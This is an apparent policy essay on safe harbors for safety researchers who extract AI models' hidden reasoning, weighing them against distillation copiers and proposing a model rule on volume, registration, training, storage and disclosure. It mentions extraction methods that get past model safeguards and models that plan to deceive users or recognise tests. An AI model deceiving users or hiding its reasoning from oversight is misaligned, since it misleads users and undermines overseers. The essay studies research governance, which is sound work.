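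Protecting a copier by mistake may harm companies less than they fear. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that copiers who add reinforcement learning can gain as much from data that companies' APIs readily supply as from the full hidden reasoning. In Anthropic's own comparison, though, a student model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a programming benchmark, against 71.8% for one trained on summaries, according to 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*.

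### Purpose, volume and training

Most definitions of good-faith research depend on the researcher's purpose, which someone copying a model can lie about. A company that registers its accounts as a "safety lab" to copy a model would meet such a definition. An engineer who extracts some of a model's reasoning out of curiosity and finds a plan to deceive users would not, because the engineer stated no safety purpose beforehand. A written statement of purpose is still worth requiring, because a false one gives the model's developer evidence of misrepresentation.

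Limits on volume have a better basis. The Frontier Model Forum explains that a student model's abilities depend partly on how many of the teacher's outputs the copier can get. But a copier can stay under a limit by using many accounts. The 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic found averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each. The NSA, CISA and FBI also say Chinese companies spread their requests across several providers to avoid detection.

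A low limit would also exclude researchers looking for something rare. Suppose a model plans to deceive its user in one session out of every thousand. A researcher who reads 300 pieces of reasoning has only about a 26% chance of seeing this, and would need to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance. At 20,000 tokens each, 3,000 pieces come to 60 million tokens, or about 1% of Epoch AI's estimate for the imitation stage of DeepSeek's R1. A limit can therefore allow useful research and still be far below what that stage used, as long as it applies to the whole project and not to each account.

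Case D is harmful because the extracted text is used in training, which outsiders can't easily see. If a rule banned only training on the extracted text, a competitor could study the text to design better training tasks and still comply. OpenAI closes this gap by also forbidding customers to use its outputs to prepare or select training material for substitute models.

A ban on all training would be too broad, because a researcher might train a small model to recognize deceptive reasoning. Interconnects cites olmOCR, which converts PDFs to clean text, as an example of a specialized model built with a larger model's outputs. CNAS (2026) notes that OpenAI offers business customers tools for distillation. A rule should forbid training a competing model, or supplying text to someone who will, but allow small research tools.

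A watermark might make that rule easier to enforce. Ma and colleagues study ways to rewrite reasoning so that it carries a mark someone can verify, which could help a company show that a rival had trained on the reasoning. But the company would have to tell safety researchers about the rewriting.

### Storage, reporting and independence

Many disclosure policies limit what researchers may keep. Thinking Machines Lab's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows them to store only the minimum data necessary to demonstrate a flaw. A copier could comply with a deletion rule by training its model before deleting the text, while a researcher who kept the text so that other scientists could check a finding would break the rule. If researchers deposited a copy with an independent body before deleting their own, others could still check the finding, but this would not stop a copier from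 training on the text before deleting it.

Under the same policy, researchers must stop as soon as they see personal data or credentials, and must use only their own accounts or accounts they have written consent to use. A copier that extracts reasoning only from its own accounts could easily comply. Panfilov and colleagues would have broken the rules by decoding other people's blocks, even though that is how they discovered the credentials in them. Rules about other people's data are worth having because they protect privacy, but they do little to identify copiers.

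A copier can also report a flaw promptly once it has all the text it wants, and the report would stop its competitors from using the same method. An honest researcher might report late because it took months to establish that a model was deceiving people, or because nobody at the company accepted reports about behavior. The second problem is becoming easier to solve. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* presents FLARE-AI, an open-source tool for filing reports. The group behind the tool wants disclosure to cover safety issues as well as security vulnerabilities.

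Independence from competitors is harder to fake than a stated purpose, because contracts and payments leave records. But a rival could hide its involvement by paying a university group through a consultancy, and a strict test could exclude a researcher whose employer once accepted an unrelated grant from another AI company. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) describes a spectrum of evaluators, from a developer's own staff to contractors to people with no contract, with gray areas throughout. That spectrum measures independence from the company being tested, but a rule on hidden reasoning also has to consider independence from that company's rivals, and someone can easily have one kind without the other.

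### HackerOne's definition of good faith

HackerOne's AI safe harbor, which SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on January 20, combines several of these tests. HackerOne meant it to build on the Justice Department's charging policy, according to CyberScoop, but the safe harbor defines good-faith research much more broadly than the policy does.

IBM's safe harbor (2025), a typical older version, protects people only if they access a computer "solely" to test or investigate a security flaw in good faith. HackerOne's leaves out "solely" and covers tests for any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". A researcher who reads hidden reasoning to find out whether a model lies would qualify more easily under HackerOne's, since lying to users is presumably an outcome the company didn't intend.

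Without "solely", a researcher can have more than one purpose, as many do, but so can a rival lab, which could publish a useful safety study and also train on the text it extracted. The statement limits this by requiring researchers to use what they learn "primarily" to promote security or safety, and by listing duplicating a system to create a competing product as conduct that may be inconsistent with good faith.

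The competing-product example describes case D well, but it has gaps. Someone who extracts reasoning and sells it to an AI developer creates no product of their own, though a company could argue that the sale was not primarily for safety. A university that trains an open model for research might count as making a competing product, because customers could use that model instead of the company's. The company also may not discover a competing product until long after the extraction, so the example is useful in a lawsuit but doesn't help a company decide what to do about an account that is extracting reasoning today.

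The promise applies to research "reported to us while this program is active". A researcher who reads 300 pieces of reasoning and finds nothing wrong should therefore report that too. Otherwise, the company could argue that the promise never covered the work.

HackerOne's statement cannot bind third parties, so the August researchers, who studied models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, would have needed a promise from each company. A researcher who reaches an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud service might need one from Microsoft as well. GitHub partly solves this problem for people who report flaws to its reward program. If a flaw also affects another company, GitHub may share details that don't identify the researcher, but only after that company commits not to take legal action. This can't help if the other company already knows who the researcher is.

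### Two kinds of finding

A researcher in case C may have both the method that got past the safeguard and what the reasoning revealed about the model to report. Transluce's disclosure policy separates security vulnerabilities from behavioral flaws, so the two would usually fall into different categories.

The method fits Transluce's definition of a security vulnerability fairly well, because model copiers have already used such methods and OpenAI has shown that it can block most attempts. The definition also requires that a leak be undesirable. Someone who thinks companies should publish their models' reasoning might dispute that, but even they would probably not want strangers to read passwords in other users' sessions.

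Most findings from hidden reasoning concern behavioral flaws. Transluce counts deception and evaluation awareness (a model recognizing when someone is testing it) among these flaws. Its case-by-case approach to advance notice might well favor publishing such a finding quickly, because news that a model deceives people could help customers choose a safer one, and copiers would gain little from it.

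So a rule should require researchers to privately report how they got the reasoning and wait before publishing that method, but let them publish what they found about the model's behavior sooner. They could describe the behavior with short quotations and leave out the method. If the reasoning contained dangerous instructions or personal information, they could withhold those parts, as Transluce's policy allows.

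Reporting the method can cut a study short, so the company could supply the rest of an agreed sample from its own records. The researcher would then have no reason to delay the report.

### Checking researchers before or after

A defense judged after the research is done lets researchers start immediately, without telling the company what they are looking for. They can also stay anonymous, at least until a dispute arises. Stanford CRFM recommends that developers let outside evaluators submit flaw reports anonymously, which is hard to combine with checking their funding and employment first.

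If courts judge good faith afterwards, they may reject a competitor's claim only once the rival model exists. Vetting researchers beforehand, as EU regulators do for social media data, can stop an impostor from getting the text, but it can also exclude amateurs and delay urgent work. Since the harm from copying grows with the amount of text, it makes sense to judge research on small samples afterwards and require vetting for large ones.

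Vetting also helps a company decide which accounts to close. In an invented example, a company screens a million accounts, of which 500 belong to copiers and 20 to safety researchers who are extracting reasoning. An automated check catches 95% of the accounts that extract reasoning and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. A slower second check then confirms 96% of the correct flags and clears 95% of the mistaken ones.

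| Invented example | Accounts | Flagged by first check | Still flagged after second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copiers | 500 | 475 | 456 |
| Safety researchers extracting reasoning | 20 | 19 | 18 |
| Everyone else | 999,480 | About 1,000 | About 50 |

About two thirds of the accounts that the first check flags belong to users who have done nothing wrong. The check wrongly flags only one ordinary account in a thousand, but there are so many ordinary accounts that these errors outnumber the copiers. The proportion depends heavily on how rare copying is. If there were 5,000 copiers instead of 500, only about one flagged account in six would belong to an ordinary user.

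The second check removes most of these mistakes. Anthropic uses a similar design against jailbreaks. Its *Next generation constitutional classifiers* explains that the first check can tolerate more false alarms because a flag leads to a closer look rather than a refusal. But in the invented example, 18 of the 20 safety researchers are still flagged after the second check. A more accurate check wouldn't help, because they did extract the reasoning. To clear them, the company needs information that isn't in their prompts, such as a registration.

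Anthropic's error rate of under 0.1% is per legitimate request, not per account. If each request independently had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a customer who sent 1,000 requests would have about a 63% chance of triggering at least one, so a company should not close an account over a single flag. According to 许, Anthropic puts stricter usage limits on accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning. It has also dealt with some attacking accounts within two hours, which leaves an unregistered researcher little time to explain.

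OpenAI looks for links between accounts and closes whole groups together, 日本時事新聞 reports. This is a good response to copiers who divide their requests among thousands of accounts, but an innocent customer whose account resembles theirs could also lose access. Appeals can correct some mistakes. OpenAI apologized to one security researcher and restored their account 11 days after banning it for "Cyber Abuse", according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

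### A model rule

A rule could combine the best-supported of these features. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has tried the whole combination. A company could promise to follow the rule, but only a law could also bind prosecutors and other companies.

- **Small samples.** Anyone may extract up to 100 pieces of reasoning without approval. If the company sues, a court decides whether they met the other conditions.
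- **Larger samples.** Researchers who want up to 3,000 pieces must first register with an independent body, which checks their plan, funding, ties to competitors and data security. The limit covers everyone working on the project.
- **Training.** Researchers may not use the text to develop a competing model or give it to anyone who would. They may train small research tools if they describe them in the registration.
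- **Other people's data.** Researchers use only their own accounts or accounts they have written consent to use. If they come across someone else's personal data or credentials, they stop and report it.
- **Reporting.** Researchers report a working method to every affected company within seven days and wait up to 60 days before publishing it. The company supplies the rest of any registered sample. Researchers may publish what they learn about the model's behavior without waiting.
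- **Storage.** Researchers deposit the text with the independent body, which lets other qualified researchers check it, and then delete their own copies.
- **Protection.** The company gives up legal claims against anyone who meets the conditions and keeps registered researchers' accounts open. Unregistered researchers can appeal a suspension to the independent body. The company may keep all its technical defenses.

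This rule is unnecessary in case A, where a user asks a model to explain its reasoning, because the user extracts nothing. The same is true of case B, where a researcher studies summaries, token counts and response times. That researcher needs only a simpler promise that the company's terms don't forbid automated studies of material it already shows to customers.

The rule protects case C, with registration if the sample is large. It doesn't protect case D, because the company there doesn't meet its conditions on volume, training and independence. Copiers could still tell thousands of people to each claim the small-sample protection. But each person would have to report the method within a week, and thousands of similar reports would attract attention. The rule doesn't guarantee that unregistered accounts stay open, so the model's developer could also keep closing them while it investigated.

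Suppose a registered researcher extracts 2,000 pieces of reasoning, finds evidence of deception and publishes all of them so that others can check the work. The motive is good, but anyone can train on the text, including companies that would not have passed the vetting. The rule would protect the extraction but not the publication. The researcher could instead publish statistics and short quotations, and skeptics could examine the deposited copy. The independent body might later release the full set, once the model was too old for competitors to gain much from copying it.

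An academic who receives money from a rival laboratory is harder to classify. If the rival is paying for this project or will see the text, the independent body should refuse the application. If the academic once gave the rival unrelated advice, disclosure may be enough. If the academic has a continuing consulting contract with the rival on another subject, the body could let them help design the study while a colleague without such ties holds the text. This reduces the risk of copying, but the academic could still tell the rival what the study found about the model's methods.

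### What each side would still object to

People who want a legal right to probe would object that registration brings back gatekeepers. Stanford HAI supports safe harbors partly because they would increase the scale, diversity and independence of evaluation, and vetting could reduce all three. An amateur who can't register could read only 100 pieces, which is too few to find most rare problems. The rule also leaves companies' technical defenses in place, so a researcher with full legal protection might still be unable to extract anything.

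Companies that want to keep reasoning closed would object that 3,000 well-chosen pieces could still teach a competitor something. They would also worry about the deposits, because a single body holding reasoning from several leading models would be an obvious target for theft. They may prefer a law aimed only at people who copy models. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI supports legislation to help the US government identify and sanction foreign groups that extract models' capabilities. Such a law could coexist with a safe harbor if it defined extraction narrowly enough to exclude safety researchers.

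Supporters of supervised access have a simpler objection. If an independent body can vet researchers and a company can supply most of the sample, the body could order the company to supply all of it, and nobody would need to get past a safeguard. That would be safer and would work even when the defenses were too strong to break. The best reason to protect some extraction anyway is that it lets outsiders check the company. A researcher who had independently extracted 100 pieces could compare them with the copies the company supplied and see whether it had left anything out.
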